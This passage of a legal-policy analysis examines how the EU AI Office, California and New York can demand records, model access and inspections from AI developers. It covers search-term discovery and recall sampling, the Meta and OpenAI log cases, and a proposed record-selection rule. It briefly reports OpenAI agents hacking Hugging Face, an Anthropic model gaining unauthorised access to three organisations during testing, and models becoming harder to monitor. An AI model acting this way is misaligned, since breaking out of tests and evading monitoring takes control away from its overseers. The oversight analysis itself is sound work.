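| Article 75a | Certain AI systems, including a developer's products built on its own model | Request information, enter premises, copy records, order the developer to keep records |

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, does most of this work. It began enforcing the rules for models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

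### Requests for information about a model

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply with the Act. For most of these models, the documentation includes a technical description. For the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, it also covers safety tests and risk assessments.

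"Necessary" is a stricter standard than *Morton Salt*'s "reasonably relevant". All of the engineers' messages about a safety test may be relevant to whether the test took place, but few are necessary if a dated report and a log show whether it did. However, the Commission initially decides what is necessary, and it does not have to suspect the developer of anything.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The duty to specify the information probably limits the scope of requests the most. A request like Alabama's for "all potentially relevant" material would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

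The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a request, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. A dialogue can make the later request much narrower, because the developer's staff can tell officials which log holds the answer. The developer also learns what officials are worried about before they ask it to produce anything.

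### Evaluations of a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The AI Office may do so to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" suggest that it can act without an alert.

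To evaluate a model for compliance, the Commission must be able to explain why the information it already has is insufficient. It doesn't have to meet this condition when it investigates systemic risk, and those investigations cover the models whose weights would be most damaging to lose. The Commission could therefore skip the information stage by saying that it is studying a risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate from information to evaluation to corrective measures, but this is only partly true for frontier developers.

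A request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Article 91 does not mention reasons for document requests, so the Commission must justify a request for model access more fully. Here too, the AI Office may first hold a dialogue with the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. If the developer supplies the missing test report during that dialogue, the Commission may no longer need access to the model.

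### How deep the access can go

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, requires any Commission decision demanding access to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The decision may also set minimum speeds and capacity, since a developer could otherwise formally comply by providing a connection too slow for serious testing.

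The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Officials may get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model inputs and receive its outputs. Access may also extend to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and officials may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Regulation allows officials every level of access that the developer grants its own employees, and does not limit them to that. It does not specify whether officials who need the weights must work on the developer's machines or may take a copy.

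The wording of the Commission's objective determines how much the word "appropriate" limits this access. An API is probably enough for officials to check whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but they need to be able to retrain the model to check whether someone could remove that refusal by retraining. A broad objective such as "assess the model's systemic risks" could justify nearly any item on the list. The Regulation does not require the Commission to try shallower access first or to explain why it would not be enough.

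The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that could record what officials do with the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power is justified because a developer that could read the test questions could train the model to pass them, or work out what officials suspect. But the same logs would show whether officials had kept to their stated purpose. The Regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log instead, which seems a mistake. An independent expert could hold a sealed log until the evaluation ended, and a court could then open it in a dispute.

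### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier appointments by the Commission; and any contracts with a developer or its competitors in at least the previous twelve months.

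These are factors for the Commission to weigh, and a recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would be hard to apply. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and many of the qualified ones learned the work by testing models for their developers.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security throughout the appointment. A developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert, but an objection is itself a ground for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The developer has no veto, and should not have one, because it could keep rejecting experts until the Commission appointed a friendlier one. But a developer with a plausible but unproven worry about an expert who used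 to be a competitor's contractor has little protection beyond the Commission's judgement.

### Inspections under Article 75a

Article 75a of the AI Act covers entering a developer's offices, but for AI systems, and Articles 91 and 92 don't mention such entry. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 75a to the Act. Parliament passed the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its entry into force to 27 July and the start of the AI Office's new powers to 2 August.

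The European Commission's *Article 75* sets out which systems the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and some products with their own EU safety rules. The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities normally supervise products that other businesses build on a developer's model.

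ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* lets officials enter business premises in the EU, examine books and data, copy records in any form, question staff, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. Officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, but not all of these powers are equally tied to that purpose. They may ask staff about matters "relating to the subject matter and purpose of the inspection", and may examine material relevant to their tasks. The clause on copying has no such limit. A court would probably read one into it, but the drafters could have written one. At an AI developer, the "data and other records" might include millions of customers' conversations.

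The AI Office may also order a company to retain all data and documents "deemed to be necessary" for assessing compliance. Retention intrudes much less than inspection because nobody outside the company reads the records while the order is in effect. It can still be expensive if it covers every agent transcript, and it may force the company to keep personal data it would otherwise delete.

It is less clear how much suspicion the AI Office needs. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before then. A complaint is enough to prompt the Office to act. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the form for complaints about AI systems excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. The EU courts may well still require reasonable suspicion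 for an inspection, as they do in competition cases.

An inspection goes before a national judge if national law requires authorisation or if the AI Office seeks it as a precaution. As in *Roquette Frères*, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask for explanations but not for the AI Office's file. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary, and only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision to inspect. The judge can therefore stop an inspection that the AI Office fails to explain, but has to take much of a plausible explanation on trust.

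### Limits that work and limits that depend on the Commission

The most concrete limit in Article 75a is that officials may enter only premises "located in the Union", though the AI Office can also inspect remotely. The leading American developers keep many of their staff and probably most of their internal records outside the Union.

The amending regulation is also meant to keep the AI Office from choosing whichever power has the fewest conditions. The AI Office has its own specific powers as well as the general powers of a national market surveillance authority, which checks product safety. The regulation's preamble says that where Article 75a sets conditions on a power, the AI Office "may not circumvent the conditions and limits" by relying on a related general power. A company could quote this sentence in court against an inspection disguised as a routine product check. The preamble does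 not say whether the AI Office could inspect a chatbot mainly to learn about its underlying model.

The restriction on later use does little to prevent that. Officials may use information collected under Article 75a "only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act. The AI Office could therefore inspect a company because its chatbot failed to tell users they were talking to a machine, then use what it found in a case about the model's risks. The restriction is much stricter between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the preamble, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

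Until somebody goes to court, the Commission itself applies most of the remaining limits, deciding what is necessary, what is appropriate and which documents a company must retain. A developer can ask the EU courts to annul a decision, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless a court suspends it. The Commission's duty to state a purpose and reasons gives the judge something to compare the demand with. A developer that receives a vague purpose should therefore object in writing at once, even if it intends to comply.

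A shortage of staff may limit the Commission more than any of these clauses. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, to expand supervision to at least 160 people by 2030. A small unit has good reason to request only a few useful documents, because its staff have to read whatever they receive. They could start requesting more once they have AI tools to read the documents for them.

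### What the Commission has asked for so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Under Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must not be misleading. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others and states that the developer "shall supply" the information, so a developer that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a risk.

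The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers did not receive one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This gives developers a reason to be forthcoming in voluntary talks, although the public learns even less about what officials see in those talks than about the formal requests.

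In October the Commission looked into two incidents from the summer: OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

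Most of these questions are well scoped. Each of the first three asks for a fact or a change that the company can describe, and none obviously requires it to open its message archive. The question about monitoring is more open-ended but still has an identifiable subject. However, the companies write the answers themselves, which is a weakness. Uuk also summarises an open letter from several policy organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who object that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, and to move on to evaluations and fines where necessary.

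*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that, as of 6 December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Opening them would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, which can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The Commission does not need to open proceedings to use its powers of access, since the Implementing Regulation lets it use them beforehand.

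The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Stanciuc's report cites people familiar with the matter who take the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

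The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the drafters were thinking of planned trials, and an agent that breaks out of a closed test is not obviously taking part in one. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on sale, since the exemption covers only testing before release. If the exemption applies, it weakens the demand for records as well as the case for a fine, because Article 91 allows only questions necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. A US agency could rely on *Oklahoma Press* to investigate whether its law applied, but the AI Act is less clear on whether the Commission could do the same.

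### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

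Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within fifteen days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

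SB 53 gives state officials no right to test a model, see its weights or enter an office. It doesn't require outside audits either; an earlier version would have required them annually from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but must get the evidence through ordinary subpoenas and court disclosure. The limits on scope are therefore the ones in *Morton Salt* and *Brovelli*. SB 53 does help define the question, because it requires developers to write down what they will do and then do it. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, so officials may have a better idea of what to ask for.

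New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to show officials an almost unredacted safety protocol on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

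The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the US House of Representatives, so it does not yet give officials or auditors access to developers' records. It will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The danger tests under the AI Act

Suppose an employee tells the AI Office that colleagues were using a new model before the developer had run the danger tests it promised. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which could receive such a report. The developer might settle the matter in a dialogue by producing a dated test report and an access log. If it didn't, the AI Office could send a request under Article 91.

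In a well-drafted request, officials would name the model and say they want to check whether the developer assessed its risks before employees began using it. Like the FTC in its narrower demand, they would ask for the test reports, the early access log and the record of saved versions, all of which they need to establish the order of events. They would not need a year of internal messages, at least until the dates showed that something had gone wrong.

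Article 92 would be less useful, even though it allows far deeper access. Officials who tested the model in December could learn what it can do, but not whether anyone tested it in March. Access to the hosting computers could help them determine whether employees received the same version that the testers examined. The AI Office would have to show that the developer's records did not answer this question, unless it relied on its power to investigate systemic risk.

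An on-site inspection would be difficult to justify because Article 75a concerns AI systems, while the duty to test for dangerous abilities is in the rules on models. An internal assistant built on the new model may count as a system, but failing to run this test would not normally breach the rules for that system.

The developer could also object that the AI Act does not cover the model yet. No customer has used it, and the Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. That exclusion may not cover a model that engineers use to write the code of a commercial product. The AI Office would have a stronger case if the developer later put the model on sale, because the early tests would then be part of the product's risk assessment. Even then, breaking a promise in a safety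 framework does not automatically breach the Act.

SB 53 fits the facts better. It requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally. The developer could still argue that five researchers trying out the model did not amount to extensive use. California's emergency office would have received at most a summary of the risk assessment, so the Attorney General would need a subpoena to get the access log.

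## Choosing records by search terms, dates and samples

The Attorney General can demand an access log by name, but nobody outside the company can name the messages that might explain a skipped test. To find them, someone has to turn the question into a selection rule, with instructions precise enough that two people applying them to the same files would select the same documents.

### Record types, people and dates

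The simplest way to choose records is by type, which may be enough for a structured log. For example, a computer can find the earliest entry in which an employee's account used the model, so nobody has to read the other entries. But this search will miss anyone who used the model through a shared account or on a machine that kept no log. Officials also can't request a type of record they don't know exists, so they should first ask the developer for a list of its record systems. The list reveals very little and may avoid a much broader demand later.

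Messages need more limits, and the usual one is to name the people whose files the developer must search. Lawyers call these people custodians. Searching only the files of senior staff, the obvious choice because they approve things, can miss important records. Senior staff tend to receive summaries, and the engineer who knew that a test had failed may never have written to them. At an AI developer, an automated job or an AI agent may also run a test and write the results to a shared folder that belongs to no one, and a search limited to named people would miss it.

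Date limits are the easiest to apply and the hardest to dispute, but they miss what happened outside the window. A search that starts in March, for example, would miss a January decision to drop a test scheduled for March. A file may also carry the date of its last edit, so a report written in February and corrected in May can fall outside a search that ends in April. A rule should specify which date applies.

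### Search terms and machine-assisted review

Search terms work well when the relevant documents contain distinctive words, but badly when people express the same idea in many ways. The classic study is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), which examined about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed their searches had found at least three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found only about a fifth. The case concerned an accident, but many of the people involved had avoided that word and written about an "event" or a "situation".

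Search software has improved since 1985, but investigators still have to guess which words people used. Engineers usually refer to an unreleased model by a code name, and call a danger test an "eval" or use the name of the dataset. Someone who had doubts about skipping the test may have written only "are we sure about this?" Keywords can also pick out agent transcripts, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, but an AI agent's vocabulary is harder to guess.

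In machine-assisted review, people mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these examples to rank the rest. The reviewers read from the top of the ranking, correct the software's mistakes, and stop when relevant documents become rare. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, compared this method with lawyers reading every document. They found that the machine-assisted teams generally did at least as well at finding relevant documents and handed over far fewer irrelevant ones. The study used two of the more successful teams, so it shows how well the method can work when used skilfully.

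The software can still miss a kind of document that none of the examples resembled. It also has trouble with a message like "ok, go ahead", which means nothing without the rest of the thread. A current language model can read the whole thread and work from the question in plain English, which removes some of the guesswork. But an AI developer would probably use its own model, and a regulator has no reason to trust that model's judgement about records concerning the company that trained it. Whichever method is used, someone needs to measure how much relevant material it missed.

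### Measuring what a search missed

Suppose a developer holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant to the question. Search terms return 40,000 documents, and 4,000 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| Not returned | 1,000 | 959,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, here 4,000 out of 40,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned, here 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. This is a fairly good search. Only one document in 200 was relevant in the files as a whole, so the share of relevant documents is twenty times higher among those returned. But nine out of ten documents that the developer hands over are still irrelevant to the question.

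Suppose broader terms bring the total to 150,000 documents, 4,750 of them relevant. Recall rises to 95%, but precision falls to about 3%. The investigators would read 110,000 more documents to find 750 more relevant ones, or about 147 for each, compared with ten for each in the original search. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on what the documents are for. Recall of 80% is plenty for showing that a practice was widespread. If the whole case depends on one email, a search with 80% recall has roughly a one in five chance of missing it.

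In practice, nobody knows the figures in the bottom rows of the table. Anyone can count and read the returned documents, but not how many of the other 960,000 are relevant without further review. Reading a random sample of the unreturned documents gives an estimate. The true rate there is 1,000 out of 960,000, or about 0.1%, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about three relevant documents. If it contains exactly three, the estimate is 3/3,000 of 960,000, or 960 missed documents, which is close to the true 1,000.

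That estimate is imprecise. With three relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 200 to about 2,800, so recall could be between 59% and 95%. A sample of 30,000 would contain about 31 relevant documents and narrow the range for recall to between 74% and 86%. Precision depends mainly on how many relevant documents turn up in the sample, and hardly at all on how many documents the search left unreturned. When relevant documents are rare, it takes a large sample to find enough of them.

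Often the sample contains no relevant documents, and the rule of three then gives the upper limit. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance that *n* random documents include no relevant ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if reviewers find no relevant documents among *n* random ones, they can be 95% confident that the relevant share of the pile is below about 3/*n*. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is about 0.1%.

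In a pile of 960,000, however, a rate of 0.1% is 960 documents. A clean sample therefore shows that the search missed few documents relative to the size of the pile, but it could still have missed hundreds. A random sample is also unlikely to find a particular document. If one email in the pile proves that an executive cancelled the tests, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including it.

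A reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant would report about 30 false finds in this sample, ten times the number of real ones. A second person should therefore check every document that the first one marks. The sample also intrudes on privacy, since nearly everything in it is irrelevant by design. But having one outsider read 3,000 documents in the developer's office is much less intrusive than sending the regulator the 110,000 extra documents that the broader terms would have selected.

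### Meta's search terms

The European courts dealt with these problems in two cases that Meta, then called Facebook, brought against the European Commission. The Commission suspected the company of abusing its market power through its use of data and Marketplace, its classified ads service. The interim order by the President of the General Court (2020) in the data case describes how the search terms came about.

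In March 2019 the Commission sent Facebook more than 100 questions. Facebook's outside lawyers chose keywords, searched the files, and decided which results were relevant. The Commission had asked for internal documents by category and expected many, but received only a handful, according to the lecture slides *T-451/20* (2026). It had some reason to expect more because a UK parliamentary committee had published leaked Facebook documents a few months earlier.

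So in November 2019 the Commission took over selecting the documents. It demanded every document that certain people had written or received since the start of 2013 and that contained certain terms. It used the keywords Facebook had chosen for one group of people and wrote its own for the other, drawing on Facebook's earlier answers and the documents published in London. Using these sources was a sensible way to learn the company's vocabulary, though few regulators will have leaked documents to work from.

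Facebook objected, and several months of negotiation followed. A new decision in May 2020 changed the search terms and cut the number of people covered from 58 to 3. Facebook faced a possible penalty of €8 million a day for not complying. Even with three people, the search terms in the data case matched 729,417 documents. Jalabert-Doury and Wilks (2023), in *EU General Court Rules on Protection of Private Data in Competition Investigations*, put the total at about 2,500 search terms and more than a million documents.

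The terms included very ordinary phrases such as "big question", "for free", "shut down" and "not good for us". Over seven years, three executives will have had many reasons to write that something was "not good for us". They might write it about the product of a competitor they wanted to squeeze, which is presumably why the phrase was chosen, but they might also write it about a newspaper article or a new tax.

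The company handed over 645,459 documents and went to court over the remaining 83,958, about 12% of the total. It said these included wills, letters to doctors, child guardianship papers, security assessments of its buildings and correspondence with heads of state. It wanted its outside lawyers to be able to withhold whatever they judged irrelevant.

### The data room

The President of the General Court refused that request. He reasoned that if a company under investigation or its lawyers could decide which documents were relevant, the Commission might never see the ones that mattered and would have no way to check. But he accepted that once officials had read about someone's illness, a court could not undo that by later annulling the demand. He therefore suspended the demand for documents that both contained sensitive personal data and were unconnected with the company's business, until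 the Commission set up a procedure for examining them.

Under that procedure, the company picks out these documents and sends them to the Commission separately. They go into a virtual data room, an online space with restricted access, where as few investigators as possible can read them. An equal number of the company's lawyers watch, in person or remotely. The officials choose the documents they consider relevant, and the lawyers can comment before anything enters the investigation file. If the two sides disagree about a document, it stays off the file while the lawyers explain their objection, and a director in the Commission's competition department can decide. The Commission's amending decision also let the company black out names, but officials could ask for the full version if the investigation needed it.

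The room limits how many people see a private document and can keep it off the file. The investigators still see it, because they do the sorting themselves; a filter team kept apart from the investigation would prevent that. The referee is also a Commission official, which is a weakness, though the presence of opposing lawyers makes a careless decision less likely. The room is still a much better way to handle the private papers that a broad search inevitably catches than sending everything to the whole team.

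### The judgments of 2023 and the appeal

Meta then argued that the whole demand was unlawful because the terms would inevitably catch many irrelevant documents. Courthouse News reported that at a hearing in June 2022, Meta's lawyers compared the Commission to a trawler "hoovering up the whole seabed". The General Court dismissed both cases on 24 May 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023) notes that this was the court's first ruling on a demand based on search terms.

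EU competition law lets the Commission ask for "all necessary information". The court held that information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it asked, that the information might help establish whether an infringement had occurred. The Commission did not have to justify each search term separately. Meta had criticised some terms as examples of a general problem, because it thought going through them one by one was unreasonable, if not impossible. The court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application, and presumed the others valid. It did not consider terms that Meta first mentioned in its later reply. It found none of the challenged terms unlawful.

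This standard is hard for a company facing 2,500 search terms to meet, but Meta was better placed than most. By 2020 its lawyers had run the searches and examined the disputed documents. They could have listed the fifty worst terms, with the number of documents each returned and the share that were irrelevant, and asked the court to strike out those terms. The judges made clear that they could annul a demand for some terms and leave the rest in force.

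The Commission said that a court should examine the search terms themselves, not the documents they returned. In 2020 the President found this unconvincing at first sight, because the documents had already been identified and a court could simply look at them. The 2023 judgment came closer to the Commission's view. In its appeal in the Marketplace case, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 3 August 2023 by Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), Meta objects that the judges considered the terms "wholly in the abstract". It argues that the Commission knew beforehand that most of the results would be irrelevant, and that the necessity requirement means nothing if nobody can judge necessity until after the search.

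At the appeal hearing in November 2025, Meta accused investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish", according to Crofts (2025) in *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*. In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss both appeals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarises his view that necessity cannot depend on purely quantitative criteria. Courthouse News quotes him writing that the search terms could be lawful even if "some, or even most" of the documents proved irrelevant. He also thought that the Commission could take documents without using the data room if they mixed personal and business matters. His opinion does not bind the judges. Foo (2026), in *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight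 against EU antitrust demands*, wrote that they would rule in the coming months, but they seem not to have ruled by early December.

Rantos is right that a majority of irrelevant documents proves little. In the numerical example above, the search is a good one even though 90% of the documents it returns are irrelevant. But if a term's results contain no higher a proportion of relevant documents than the company's files as a whole, the term works no better than picking documents at random. The company can test this in an afternoon by running each term and having someone read 200 random results. A regulator that did this before making its demand final would have an answer to Meta's complaint, and would probably have dropped the term "for free".

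The Commission fined Meta €798 million in the Marketplace case in November 2024, while the appeals were pending. The fine shows that the investigation had substance, but not whether the broad search terms contributed to it.

### The ChatGPT logs

American judges have gone further and ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations not filtered by search terms. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and the courts combined them in Manhattan. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and the best evidence was its past responses.

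Much of that evidence was disappearing, because OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those from conversations that users had deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, but not OpenAI's products for large companies and universities. OpenAI complained that this broke its privacy promises to people with no part in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations mostly ended on 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

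The order did not give the publishers access to any conversations, and OpenAI had tens of billions, too many to read, so the two sides negotiated over a random sample. According to OpenAI, the publishers had at one point asked for 1.4 billion conversations. By the summer of 2025 they wanted 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million from a period of about two years, and the publishers accepted.

A sample of 20 million conversations was enough for an overall estimate. OpenAI later said that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant conversations. A count of 2,000 has a margin of error of about 4%. A sample six times as large would contain 12,000 relevant conversations and cut the margin to just under 2%, which would hardly change anyone's argument. The larger sample would have been more useful for comparing months, because 2,000 conversations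 over two years is only about 83 a month, with a margin of error above 20%.

In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to run search terms over the 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. The publishers had expected the whole sample and asked the court to order it. Judge Wang did so on 7 November, on condition that OpenAI first remove information that identified the users. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order exposed the private conversations of millions of people to find a tiny number of relevant ones. A court had ordered a sample of five million records in a music publishers' case against Anthropic, but OpenAI argued that those records were single prompts with their answers, and that a whole conversation reveals much more about the person who wrote it.

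Judge Wang refused on 2 December, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Conversations that did not reproduce any articles could still be relevant because OpenAI was relying on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, and other uses of ChatGPT bear on that defence. The judges also thought the privacy risk acceptable because the sample was a tiny part of all the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the conversations and how they could use them. Judge Stein added that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephones the government taps. He also found no rule requiring courts to choose the least intrusive way of getting evidence.

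The reasoning about relevance is sound. Measuring how often something happens requires knowing how often it doesn't, so the irrelevant conversations are needed too. Search terms would also miss answers that closely paraphrased an article without repeating its words, and finding out how many there were would require looking outside the search results. But neither purpose obviously requires the full text of 20 million conversations. OpenAI could have handed over the search results and, say, 100,000 random conversations from the rest, which the publishers could have used to check the search and describe what people generally do with ChatGPT. Removing names also gives limited protection when users paste in their CVs or describe their divorces in detail.

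A regulator should be careful about citing this dispute, because private litigation follows different rules. The judges could compare the request with specific claims, because the publishers had already filed a complaint and OpenAI had chosen its defence. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow each side to get material that is relevant to those claims and defences and proportionate to the needs of the case. An agency usually investigates before there is any complaint, under whatever relevance test its own statute and the courts impose. But a lawsuit gives the records to an opponent, sometimes a competitor, which is a reason for more caution than when they go to a public body. The AI Office would have to explain why it needed 20 million conversations to assess compliance with the AI Act, and could not demand them just because a New York court let a newspaper have them.

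### Who should write the rule

The developer knows its code names and where its records are but has an interest in not finding them, while the regulator wants to find them but lacks that knowledge. American courts in civil lawsuits generally let the party that holds the documents choose how to search them. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a judge who had long promoted machine-assisted review refused to make the city use it, because the city was entitled to pick its own method as long as the results were adequate. Leaving the choice to the party with the documents works tolerably when the other side can challenge the results before a judge who already knows the case.

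Letting the developer select the records works less well in an investigation, as the Commission found in 2019 when Facebook's lawyers made the selection. But the Commission's own search terms were so broad partly because its officials were guessing from outside the company. It is better to split the job. The regulator writes the question and makes the final decision on the selection rule. The developer supplies the list of record systems and the code names, runs the proposed terms, and reports how many documents each term returns before handing any over. The regulator, or an auditor working for it, draws a random sample of the documents that were not selected, because a developer that chose its own sample could leave out damaging ones.

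Letting a regulator check the search gives officials a say in how a private company searches its own files, and developers may object to that. Without that check, though, the regulator's alternative is to demand the files themselves.

### A selection rule for the danger tests

For the question of whether the developer ran its promised tests before internal use, most of the rule can do without search terms:

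1. The developer supplies the safety framework that was in force at the time, and the dated report and results file for each test it promised to run on the new model.
2. It searches its access logs for the earliest use of any version of the model by an employee outside the testing team. It supplies that entry and the entries for the next 30 days, with job titles in place of names.
3. It supplies the hashes of the version that the testers examined and of the versions in those entries.
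4. If all the promised tests came before the first entry and the hashes match, the search ends there.
5. Otherwise, the developer searches the messages of the head of testing, the manager who approved internal access and the engineer who switched it on, from two weeks before the first entry until two weeks after it. The search looks for the model's name or code name in the same thread as the name of a promised test, or as "eval", "skip", "waive", "postpone" or "exception".
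6. The developer reports the number of results for each term before it hands over any messages. If fewer than five in a random 200 results for a term are relevant, the regulator narrows or drops that term, or explains in writing why it needs it.
7. The regulator generates random numbers to select 1,500 of the messages that the search did not return. An auditor reads them at the developer's office and takes away only the relevant ones.

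With the 30 days of entries in the second step, the regulator can apply either reading of "internal use" (the first trial by a few researchers or the release to all engineers) without asking for more records. The regulator doesn't need to take a random sample of the logs, because a computer can search every entry. A sample could also miss a single early use, which would break the promise.

Suppose the three people sent and received 20,000 messages in those four weeks and the search returned 600. If the auditor finds nothing relevant in a sample of 1,500 from the remaining 19,400, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.2%, or at most about 39 missed messages. One of those could still be the message that matters, and no search will find a decision that two managers made only in conversation. If the auditor does find a relevant message, the regulator should look at why the terms missed it.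 The staff may have had their own name for the tests, in which case the developer adds that name and runs the search again.

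## The plain view problem in digital searches

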